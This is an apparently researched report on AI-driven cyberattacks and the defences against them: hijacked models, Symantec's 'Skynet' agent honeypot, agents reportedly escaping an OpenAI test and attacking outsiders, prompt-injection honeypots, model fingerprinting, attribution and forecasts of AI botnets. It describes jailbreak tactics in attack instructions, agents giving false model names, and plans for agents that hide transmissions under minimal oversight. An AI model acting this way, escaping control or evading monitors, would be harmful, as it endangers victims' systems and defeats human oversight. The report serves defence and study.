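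If the owner runs the model on its own server, there may be no bill for each request, so the owner might notice only that the model had become slower. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. Ollama does not require a password by default. About half of the servers could carry out actions as well as produce text. Many of them probably run only small models, but an AI system could use those for simpler work.

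Other criminals sell stolen access. Infobae describes an underground market that offered models from more than 30 providers for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. The provider would then see only the account of the person whose key was stolen. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a separate campaign that searched for MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. By the end of January 2026, this campaign accounted for 60% of the attack traffic researchers were recording. An exposed MCP server can give an intruder a route into the owner's network as well as access to a model.

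Someone who steals access to a model has to send it instructions, and these are unusually good evidence. In a case from June 2026, Sysdig captured the full design of an attack tool because the tool sent all its instructions with every request. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* (2026) describes three operators who used the firm's decoy AI servers between March and May. According to Infobae, one of them sent a message of 140,000 characters that set up an attack harness and directed it at a French auction site. The decoy also recorded the message's instruction never to reveal the harness's name in any log. However, researchers had set up these servers to read incoming requests, which someone who has left a server open by mistake is unlikely to do.

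An intruder can also combine the theft with a break-in. In a case Unit 42 investigated, a human-directed group of agents stole a company's cloud keys and then used the company's own AI services for later steps of the intrusion. An outside observer would have seen a customer using services it normally paid for.

An operation that uses someone else's model can need very little data of its own. Trend Micro found a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, whose owner ran it by giving an AI agent orders in Russian. The information the agent needed fitted into three text files, which would fill four printed pages. One file listed six steps for a new session with the agent to rebuild the botnet's command and control on another server. A carrier looking for terabyte-sized transfers would not detect an AI system that worked this way.

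### Symantec's decoy and the "Skynet" agent

In the summer of 2026, an attack tool sent a complete set of instructions to what appeared to be an unprotected AI model but was a honeypot belonging to the security company Symantec. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) gives the fullest account. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They directed it to look for new targets, break into web applications, steal databases and keys, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The tool's operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

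People built the agent, chose its aims and wrote its instructions, including passages meant to persuade the model not to refuse. One described reading secret keys as normal programming work, and another gave the model the role of a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that used a model hijacked from one victim to attack another. The agent's software prompted the hijacked model for the next step, received a plan and ran the chosen tool against the target, so it depended on computers in at least two places. The model's owner could have read the plan but would not have seen the break-in, while the target could have seen the break-in but would not have been able to tell from its logs which model had planned it.

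The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for settings files, although the total is sometimes mistaken for the size of the Skynet campaign. The published accounts describe one delivery of the agent's instructions and, a day later, a related request from a different address. The second request contained a hidden script for installing XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The script searched for servers that handle video from security cameras and disguised the miner there as a file called .trace.

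The honeypot did not run the tools or the script, so it recorded what the agent was meant to do but not whether it worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent deployed miners and stole credentials, but notes that Symantec did not report how many attackers there were or how many victims they compromised. According to iXBT Live, a Russian technology site, the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in large real-world attacks. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be zero.

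The design still matters for detection. The agent was supposed to find more keys and open models as it went, which Symantec described as "with each compromise capable of funding the next". An AI system with no operator could sustain itself in the same way. Using Monero would also make the money harder to trace, because its ledger conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the miners, which use a lot of processing power and have to send their results to another computer.

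### The estimate of 2028 to 2030

The March report uses time horizons to estimate when fully autonomous systems might become possible. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes half the time. The researchers set the threshold at one working month, which they count as 192 hours. For software work, they started with GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model with a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes log2(192 / 6.57), or about 4.9, doublings. At seven months per doubling, the estimated date is late 2028. For hacking tasks, they started from a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there takes about 7.2 doublings, and at eight months each, the estimated date is spring 2030.

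Small changes in the assumptions shift these dates considerably. If horizons doubled every four months, both dates would fall in the second half of 2027. But a 50% success rate may be too low a standard for an intruder that must avoid being caught. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2's horizon was only 55 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, the software date would move to mid-2030. The researchers call the estimate a rough sketch.

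Some of what they expected happened within months. Their report includes a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which an American intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July 2026. That month Sysdig also reported JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign that it believes a language model carried out from start to finish. Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER* describes how the agent searched a hijacked server for cloud and AI keys, then broke into a second server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and demanded Bitcoin. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and corrected its code within 31 seconds.

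These cases suggest that the estimate underestimated hacking ability, at least against weakly protected targets. They are much weaker evidence of whether an AI system could keep itself running. In the published accounts of the July intrusion, the agents used machines outside OpenAI, but nothing indicates that they copied their models there. OpenAI could still switch the agents off. JADEPUFFER collected keys that might have given it access to other models, but the account does not say that it used them to survive, and the ransom was presumably meant for a person. Under the March report's definition, a system has to both hack into computers and keep itself running, so the events of 2026 have not yet shown that the estimate was wrong.

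### Could an AI-run botnet take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much shorter timeline in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes his warning that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm, behaving like the July agents, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". That period runs from March to September 2027. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast is hard to test because he said only that a swarm could be capable of this, which might be true even if no swarm did it.

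Gulf News quotes two critics who reject the idea that the July agents had gone rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what they had been trained to do and communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. He blames extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the intrusion an example of negligence.

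Both may be right about July, since OpenAI admits that its staff missed warnings. If so, better-run tests would make a repeat less likely. But their objections concern why the agents attacked, while Amodei's forecast is mainly about what a stronger swarm could do. An AI system only following badly chosen instructions could spread as far as one with aims of its own. The Morris worm did what its author had programmed it to do, and it disabled thousands of machines.

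John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has a more direct objection to the forecast. He says the most capable models need massive data centres, and that very few computers in the world could host them. A model split across hijacked home computers would run slowly. Forty-two machines with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each could just hold the 1-terabyte model, but all of them would have to work in turn to produce each word fragment of a reply. If each step took 50 milliseconds, one fragment would take about two seconds and a 1,000-fragment reply about 35 minutes.

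However, a botnet does not need a model on every machine. Conficker infected millions of computers with a small program that received commands from elsewhere. An AI system could run its model on a few dozen good processors and put small implants on everything else. Thickstun's point therefore applies more to the number of places the model could hide than to how far the implants could spread. If defenders found and shut down those few places, the implants would stop receiving commands but would remain on the victims' machines.

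A large botnet directed by an AI system seems plausible within Amodei's period, since people already run botnets through AI agents. Control of the entire internet seems implausible because its networks are too varied and too many organisations would try to stop the system. Thickstun says he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that one of these models could copy itself to other systems.

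## Decoy servers that recognise AI attackers

An escaped AI system would have to contact any machine it tried to enter, and some of those machines might be honeypots. The owner of a honeypot decides what an intruder finds there, and can choose things to which a language model, a script and a person would respond differently, whereas the victim of a real intrusion has only the requests the intruder happened to send. Symantec's decoy recorded an agent's full instructions because it posed as a model the agent could use, but most decoys pose as ordinary servers and receive only requests and commands.

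### A planted instruction and a stopwatch

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) described one of the first decoys for catching AI agents. The decoy imitated a server that accepts SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote machine. Its login message, some of its files and its replies to common commands contained instructions for language models to do something odd before continuing, such as entering a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president. Planting such text for a model to follow is called prompt injection. An ordinary script could not interpret the instructions. If a visitor complied, the decoy then displayed a request for the visitor's original instructions.

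A person could also read the passage and comply, so the researchers measured response times. In their own tests, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have been enough to identify an AI agent, because most of the scripted attacks on the honeypot were just as fast.

The researchers ran the honeypot at ten addresses in various countries and made sure that Shodan and Censys listed it. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions. They judged eight of these, about one in a million, to be potential AI agents. They called a visitor a potential agent if it followed the planted instruction, and a confirmed agent if it also answered quickly. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr's post with a slightly earlier count, lists seven potential agents and one confirmed. One visitor followed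 the instruction but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was probably a person.

By December 2025, Palisade Research's website for the project, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so some may have been the same agent. A false alarm rate of one in a million interactions would have been enough to produce all 14.

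The share of AI agents stayed at around one in a million during the year in which spies used Claude against some 30 organisations. This is weak evidence of how common AI attacks were, because the honeypot covered only public SSH servers. Reworr and Volkov warned that attackers with better-protected targets might never visit it. Some agents may also have visited but ignored the planted text.

### Information in return for access

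*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to identify an AI attacker without planting instructions for it. The title refers to a biblical story in which guards recognised their enemies by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth". The researchers' decoys offer something an attacker wants, but visitors must first supply information that differs from one model to another.

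One decoy imitates an MCP server and offers passwords and keys for systems at electricity substations. To open a session, an AI agent has to name the model it runs on. It then has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change, each at least 80 characters long. Many companies require such records from their staff, so the request looks normal.

The defender sees only what the agent sends to the decoy, not the agent's conversation with the model. The researchers try to identify the attacker's configuration, meaning the model and the harness around it, from these traces, a process called fingerprinting.

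They also compared their method with prompt injection, using five models. The agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs when the service required it, but in none of the 30 runs that used a planted instruction to request it. All the agents recognised the instruction as an injection, and some warned their operators about the trap. Yet they sent something to the address in the instruction 27 times, such as an empty message or a placeholder, which an ordinary script would not have done. Planted instructions may therefore still reveal that a language model is present, which was the purpose of the 2024 honeypot, but they no longer seem to be a good way to learn which one.

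### How much a gate reveals

Pasquini and colleagues use the word gate for any point at which a visitor can act by supplying an input, such as a password or a log entry. A gate is useful if different configurations tend to supply different inputs. For two configurations, the researchers measure this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each possible input:

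TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The distance is 0 if the two configurations give every input with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same input. The discriminative power of gate g is the expected distance between two different configurations, c and c′:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(c), g(c′))],

where g(c) is the distribution of the inputs that configuration c supplies. Suppose a gate asks for a log entry and the analyst looks only at the first word. The figures in this table are invented.

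| First word | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Planned" | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| "Change" | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Any other word | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The distance between A and B is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. Between A and C it is 0.1, and between B and C it is 0.4. If all pairs count equally, the gate's discriminative power is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.33.

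If an analyst knows that the visitor is equally likely to be A or B, one word is enough to guess correctly at most (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75% of the time. For A and C the best rate is only 55%, so a gate with a fair average score may still be nearly useless for telling a particular pair apart. A gate that only records a visit to the home page scores close to 0, because nearly every visitor sends the same request.

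Longer texts contain more clues than a single word. Asking for several texts helps too, but less if the agent repeats itself. In one recorded run, the model Kimi K3 asked for the keys to a second substation and reused the texts it had written for the first, changing only the site's name.

Nobody can calculate the discriminative power of a real gate exactly, because that would require knowing how often each configuration gives every possible answer. The researchers instead let AI agents attack each decoy and had another agent try to sort the traces by attacker. Afterwards, they asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a trap. A further agent used the results to revise the decoy.

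### Declared names and writing style

The main test covered 15 models in three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 also ran in a fourth, Claude Code. The agents had seven kinds of task, from looking for vulnerabilities to leaving a way back in, and each task was worded in five ways. The researchers ran six attacks for each pair of model and harness in the core tests.

The agents gave a false name at least once in 32% of runs, although nobody had told them to. It was usually a placeholder or the name of a retired model. Of the 15 models, 13 claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly because that name is common in their training text. One agent running Grok 4.6 sent 123 opening messages under 69 different names or spellings.

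The decoys refuse model names that have the wrong format or appear on a list of common false answers, and the analyst takes the first name that passes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six outdated names before its own. Across all the runs in which a decoy asked for a name, the first answer was right 76% of the time, and the first answer to pass the filter was right 89% of the time.

If the server receives no acceptable name, the analyst identifies the model by its writing style. A program breaks the agent's texts into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to sequences that are uncommon in the whole collection. It then averages the results into a profile of the run, compares that profile with stored profiles of known models and picks the most similar one. Adding a model requires only a few sample attacks by it.

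The table gives the share of runs in which the researchers identified the model correctly. Ranges cover both familiar conditions and tests in which the type of task or the harness was new to the classifier.

| Decoy | Declared name alone | Writing style alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Change desk for messages between AI agents | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | No text collected | Not tested |

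Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style does help identify the model. But the headline accuracy of about 90% comes mostly from agents that gave their own names, and adding style raised it by only two or three percentage points.

An operator can tell an agent to give a particular false name, so the researchers tested this with six models on the change desk. The agents complied in 92% of runs, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name. Identification by style fell only from 81% to 77%. These style figures are higher than those in the table, perhaps because this test used only six models on one task and the researchers had samples of those models doing the same kind of work.

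The researchers then changed the rule to accept a name only if they had writing samples from that model, and accuracy rose to 79%. The new rule worked because none of the three false names belonged to a model with samples. If an operator chose the name of a model with samples, the analyst would also have to check whether the writing style matched the name. The agents in this test hid only their names and were not told to change how they wrote.

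### Probing the harness

The choice of harness affects the text much less, so the researchers built a separate decoy to test how the harness handles data and commands. The decoy imitates a system for updating many machines and contains a log with three secrets in different formats.

Some harnesses mask part of a secret before the model can read it. For example, OpenClaw masks a password that appears in a web address, but Hermes Agent leaves it visible. If the visitor later uses that password in full, it is probably not running OpenClaw. Hermes Agent masks another of the three secrets, which OpenClaw leaves visible. OpenCode and Claude Code mask none of them, so other probes are needed to tell those two apart.

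One such probe delays an answer for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end the request before then, some let the model continue while the request is still open, and others wait. The decoy also records whether several checks arrive together or one after another. Each result eliminates some candidate harnesses. The researchers took the rules for doing this from the source code of about 20 harnesses before they ran the test.

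The method identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% to 96% across the four harnesses. In 44% of runs, only the harness could have produced the evidence, and the method was correct in all of these. Most of the other correct answers relied on behaviour that the model might also have caused, for example by setting its own time limit. The method failed six times, which implies only about 75 runs in total. Three of the failures were in sessions of four to six requests, too short for any probe to give a clear result.

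Because Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, some of the marks that seem to be Claude Code's could come from the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) avoids this problem by running three open-source web agents on the same model, so differences in their traces come from the software around it. It collects those traces from the encryption handshake, the web requests and the agent's actions in the browser. But these agents did harmless tasks on a test website, so the results may not apply to an attack.

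### What the laboratory results leave untested

*Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of AI agents that use web browsers, distinguishes closed-set from open-set fingerprinting, which helps in judging these figures. Closed-set fingerprinting assumes that every visitor is on a list of known agents, while open-set fingerprinting must also be able to classify a visitor as unknown. The study tests the open-set case by leaving one agent out of the training data and checking whether the classifier labels it as unknown.

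Pasquini and colleagues call their style classifier open-set because an analyst can add new models without retraining it. But it always picks the nearest stored profile, and in the main test it had profiles of all 15 models. They tested the classifier by holding out tasks and harnesses in turn, but never a model. An analyst who relied on style would therefore mistake a sixteenth model for one of those 15. This matters for the worst cases, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, and nobody outside OpenAI could have had samples of its writing.

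A declared name can identify a model that is not on the list. In a small deployment on the internet, one decoy recorded DeepSeek V4.1 in a harness made by DeepSeek, neither of which had been in the tests. But the researchers could not check whether names recorded outside the laboratory were correct, and in the tests a third of runs included at least one false name.

Real attackers also use some models more than others, whereas the laboratory runs used them all equally. Suppose the style classifier is right in 54% of runs and spreads its errors evenly over the other 14 names, so that each wrong name comes up in about 3.3% of runs. If a model drives 100 out of 10,000 real attacks, the classifier would correctly name it in 54 of them and wrongly name it in about 327 of the other 9,900. An analyst who believed the classifier when it gave that name would be right only about 14% of the time. This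 is the base-rate problem again, although the names the agents declare would reduce it if the agents were honest.

In the laboratory, the researchers pointed each agent at the decoy and told it to attack. A real agent may look at thousands of machines and leave after only a few requests, and the shortest sessions in the harness test also ended that quickly. The four harnesses tested did not include ARTEX, by then the best-known attack harness in criminal use. The researchers also refined their decoys using attacks by models from the same group of 15, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be for new models.

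The study included no people or ordinary scripts, so it does not show how often the decoys would misclassify a person as an AI. As with Sysdig's intruder, a person who pasted in a chatbot's text could leave the same traces as an agent.

### Trace: identifying a model from its commands

Trace, a method by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, identifies an AI attacker from the commands it types on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace correctly identified the model family in 98% of sessions when choosing among seven models.

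That is far higher than the 36 to 54% for writing style, but the Trace test was easier. It had half as many candidates, and each family contained only one model, so the method never had to distinguish closely related models. Pasquini and colleagues had to distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.3-Flash, and two DeepSeek models from each other. The Trace test also used a single hacking exercise without variations, and drew its training and test sessions from the same set. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning how each model solves that one exercise. Nobody has published a test of the two methods on the same attacks.

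Trace has a practical advantage because it uses commands, which any SSH honeypot already records, and does not need the agent to write a report. Pasquini and colleagues' SSH decoy also stores commands, but they have not yet tried to identify models from them. Trace does not try to identify the harness.

### The Gingerbread House: moving an attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect a real web application with decoys. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will try to get in and plans fake pages and passwords. Ordinary software then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake password or sends attack code to one of the predicted weak points, the software treats them as an attacker and sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of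 the application.

The researchers first attacked 40 real applications with Claude Opus 4.8, which broke into 26 without the decoys and five with them. For ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, break-ins on the same 40 fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of its runs with the decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, its break-ins fell from 15 to none.

With the decoys in place, many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. It broke into the copies of 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The software typically recognised ARTEX after five or six requests, which took 20 to 27 seconds. Diversion begins without anyone having to read an alert, so the response is fast enough to matter against a harness that once reached deep access in 15 minutes.

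Diversion can also help investigators, because an attacker who continues on the copy leaves a longer record than one the defender blocks. Across the two versions of the defence tested, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. If such a secret later appeared in another intrusion or a criminal market, the defender would know where it came from.

The method shows that a visitor is an attacker, but not whether the attacker is an AI, a person or a scanner, or which model it is if it is an AI. A defender could find that out by adding the gates from the Shibboleth study to the copy.

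Roh and colleagues also made recognition easier than it would be on the internet by giving each attacker its own entrance, so the software never had to recognise a visitor who returned from another address. They did not compare diverting visitors with blocking them. An automatic program followed links as a normal visitor might, and the software never mistook it for an attacker in 117 runs, but the program did not log in, search or upload files. If the software mistook a real customer for an attacker, the customer would stay on the fake copy, because the software never sends anyone back.

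### Attackers who recognise decoys or never visit

In an experiment that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions covered honeypots, and 19% of the time otherwise. They say deception loses value each time someone uses it, and hope AI agents can keep producing new decoys. They have published their code, which helps defenders but also lets attackers study the traps.

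A decoy also records nothing about attackers who never visit it. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), describes a "data desert" in which researchers have few records of skilled attacks, because honeypots on the open internet mostly receive large numbers of simple ones. More decoys of the same kind would probably also record mostly simple attacks.

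Honeypots run real or imitation services, so the search engines that agents use to choose targets can list them. This gives honeypots an advantage over the network telescopes that detected the early worms. An agent that attacks every listed copy of a program may reach a decoy, but an agent targeting a particular ministry has no reason to attack one.

Defenders can detect some of those agents by placing decoys inside their own networks. Bridges and colleagues call these decoys canaries, and they are meant to reveal a break-in that has already happened. Suppose that ten of the 500 passwords stored in a company's network are fake. An intruder who tries 20 at random has about a 34% chance of trying at least one fake. An intruder who needs only one password has a 2% chance of picking a fake, so canaries work best against agents that try everything they find.

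The security company Tracebit plants instructions in its canaries to stop AI agents that read them. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that this was very effective in Tracebit's tests. Newer models might resist such text, since the agents in the Shibboleth study recognised every planted instruction. But a canary can still raise the alarm as soon as an intruder touches it, even if the instruction fails.

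### What a model's name proves

A correct identification shows which model wrote the text that reached the decoy. Defenders could use such results to track which models attackers prefer and to test their defences against those models. They cannot tell from the model's name who chose the target, whether a person approved each step or whether the same model planned the whole attack.

Like traces of ARTEX, it gives little information about the operator. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who adopt AI agents may use such similar techniques that analysts will find it much harder to tell groups apart. This would weaken the traditional method of attribution, which relies on each group having recognisable habits.

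An investigator who knows the model's name can still work out whom to ask. If the model is available only through its developer and a few cloud companies, one of them probably has a record of the requests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, 2026) proposes a way to find the account responsible. The defender plants a distinctive signal in material that the agent will read, and the provider searches its logs from that time for the same signal.

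An exact phrase is enough if the operator is not trying to hide. For an operator who is trying to hide, Chocron uses information that the agent needs for its task, so removing the signal would also make the task harder. The provider has to cooperate, and the account it finds may be stolen.

If the attacker uses an open-weight model, there may be no provider to ask who was using it. Unit 42 traced the operator in Zhuhai with the help of his exposed files, whereas the methods in the Shibboleth study could have identified only the model and the harness.

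## Deciding who is responsible: a RAND exercise and a false alarm

A government under attack may have to respond before investigators have identified a suspect, let alone a particular AI model. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, asked officials and analysts to advise an imaginary president during a cyberattack from an unknown source. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called "Robot Insurgency".

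### Four meetings about one attack

Each run lasted two hours. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. In the first turn, someone has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government cannot say who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computers worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows what the agents want, and they do not communicate.

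In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI agent that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess would make the right response much harder. Smith and colleagues therefore name rapid attribution as a key need.

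Participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents and to coordinate with other countries, including China. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronic equipment. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis, and backups for restoring critical systems. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to organise any of this.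 Participants also wanted a way to find out who had owned the agents and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed people ask for when they have no suspect, but weak evidence of what a real president would do. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 analysts. One group of 12 included only one official. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs and afterwards decided from their notes which issues had mattered most.

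Four groups is also a small sample. If only 47% of such groups would recommend a measure, all four would still recommend it about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). Even a unanimous result is therefore compatible with about half of all such groups not recommending the measure. This calculation also assumes that RAND picked its groups at random, which it did not.

The exercise also didn't test whether anyone could attribute such an attack. Participants were given the answer as certain at the start of the second turn, after one week. RAND says that in future runs it may give participants the means to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, to see how much that helps.

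### Attribution by level

Real investigators seldom get such a clear answer. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that a case is either solved or unsolvable. They divide the work into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational layer, they combine those traces with other intelligence to identify the kind of operation. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders judge who was responsible and what the motive was. Certainty tends to fall from the first layer to the last, because a log can show how somebody got in but rarely shows a motive.

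Confidence in an attribution can fall quickly when it depends on several steps. Suppose investigators are 80% sure who operated an agent. If they have the right operator, they are 80% sure that this person worked for a certain state, and if that is also right, they are 70% sure that the state ordered the attack. The probability that the whole chain is correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%, even though each step is at least 70% likely.

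Some evidence avoids this problem because it bears directly on the last question. In 1998 American investigators discovered a long series of intrusions, which they named MOONLIGHT MAZE, at the Pentagon, NASA and other institutions. Rid and Buchanan report that military analysts supplemented the traces on the victims' computers with intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The added evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they could not do from the traces alone.

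Investigators have more to establish when the intruder is an AI agent, because the software, the model and the person giving the orders can all have different origins.

| Level | Evidence for it | How someone could forge or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Files, commands, the flaws used | Copying another group's tools, or writing new code for each victim |
| Model and harness | Provider's logs, writing style, behaviour on decoys | Declaring a false model name, imitating another harness |
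| Operator | Accounts, payments, connection records, careless mistakes | Stolen accounts, hijacked routers, comments in another language |
| Responsible organisation or state | Company and payment records, intercepted orders, human sources | Front companies, forged documents, a source who lies |
| Ordered, negligent or outside control | Instructions to the agent, its reasoning, earlier warnings, attempts to stop it | Spoken orders, altered logs, a staged attempt to stop the agent |

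Investigators can correctly identify the AI model used in an attack and still blame the wrong country if they don't also identify the operator. LameHug, a piece of malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025, is an example. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), the malware contained only plain-language descriptions of its tasks. It sent these through Hugging Face to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen turned them into commands. The suspected operator was APT28, a Russian hacking group.

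Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language easy to fake, though investigators still use both to support other evidence. They give the example of Careto, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky analysed in 2014. Its servers were mostly in non-Spanish-speaking countries, but its code contained Spanish slang that Kaspersky thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use. That inference was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now that anyone can ask a language model for slang.

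Physical resources are harder to fake. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, required precise knowledge of the plant. Its makers would also have had to test it on centrifuges of the same type, which very few governments could have obtained. An AI agent could reduce the number of programmers such a project needs, but somebody would still have to obtain the centrifuges.

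Links to a particular person can be even stronger evidence. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to connect an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man named Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs in an online folder called "office", and details in them, including military hats, led the researcher to a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. Someone forging this evidence would have had to build a false online life well in advance.

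Analysts may also be inclined to produce the findings that their superiors expect, Rid and Buchanan warn. They suggest that a second team repeat the work if the stakes are high enough. Both points would matter in a case like RAND's, where China was an obvious suspect from the start and acting on the first theory could have started a war.

### Proving that nobody gave the order

Human intrusions raise the question in the table's bottom row less often than the others. People do cause damage they did not intend. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a small power cut, which could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident while spies were looking around. Even in the case of an accident, someone decided to break in, whereas an AI agent may break in without anyone having decided that it should.

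An operator may order an intrusion. It may instead be negligent, if it starts an agent for another purpose and ignores signs that the agent could attack outsiders. Or it may have lost control of the agent and be unable to stop it. One incident can fit more than one description. For example, a state might order an attack on one network and then lose control of the agent as it spreads to others. Negligence and loss of control also often occur together, as when a developer misses early warnings and later cannot stop the agent.

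One message or one credible witness can prove that someone gave an order, but proving that nobody did requires something close to the complete record, most of which belongs to the suspect. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's evidence matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. A company can accept that kind of inspection, but an intelligence service would probably refuse even if it were innocent, because the inspection would expose its other operations.

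RAND's exercise also shows why a guilty state might lie. A government that had ordered such an attack could claim it had lost control of an experiment, and might then be offered cooperation instead of facing war.

A state's claim that it lost control of its AI system is weak evidence if a state that ordered the intrusion would have almost as much reason to make it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose investigators initially consider an order and a loss of control equally likely. Suppose also that a state that had lost control would say so only 60% of the time, because some governments would be too embarrassed or would fear the consequences, and that a state that gave the order would claim a loss of control 40% of the time. Hearing the claim would then raise the probability of a loss of control from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

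The state can make its claim more convincing by giving up something an attacker would want to keep, such as the agent's original instructions or the keys and addresses that victims need to find and remove every implant. It could also let foreign investigators examine the computers where the agent started and check the state's records against the victims' logs, which the state cannot rewrite. If the state later used the stolen data, that would count against it, though an opportunistic government might also use data it had never ordered anyone to steal.

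An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to who is responsible for it. A program that copies itself from machine to machine, contacts nobody and makes no demands may seem to have nobody in charge, but the US Army wants a weapon that behaves like this. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises documents that The Intercept obtained about a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. The agents are meant to find targets on their own, report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they have to make and erase themselves when finished. According to a project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one scenario shown to vendors, someone loads the agent onto a laptop, and it makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer on the same network.

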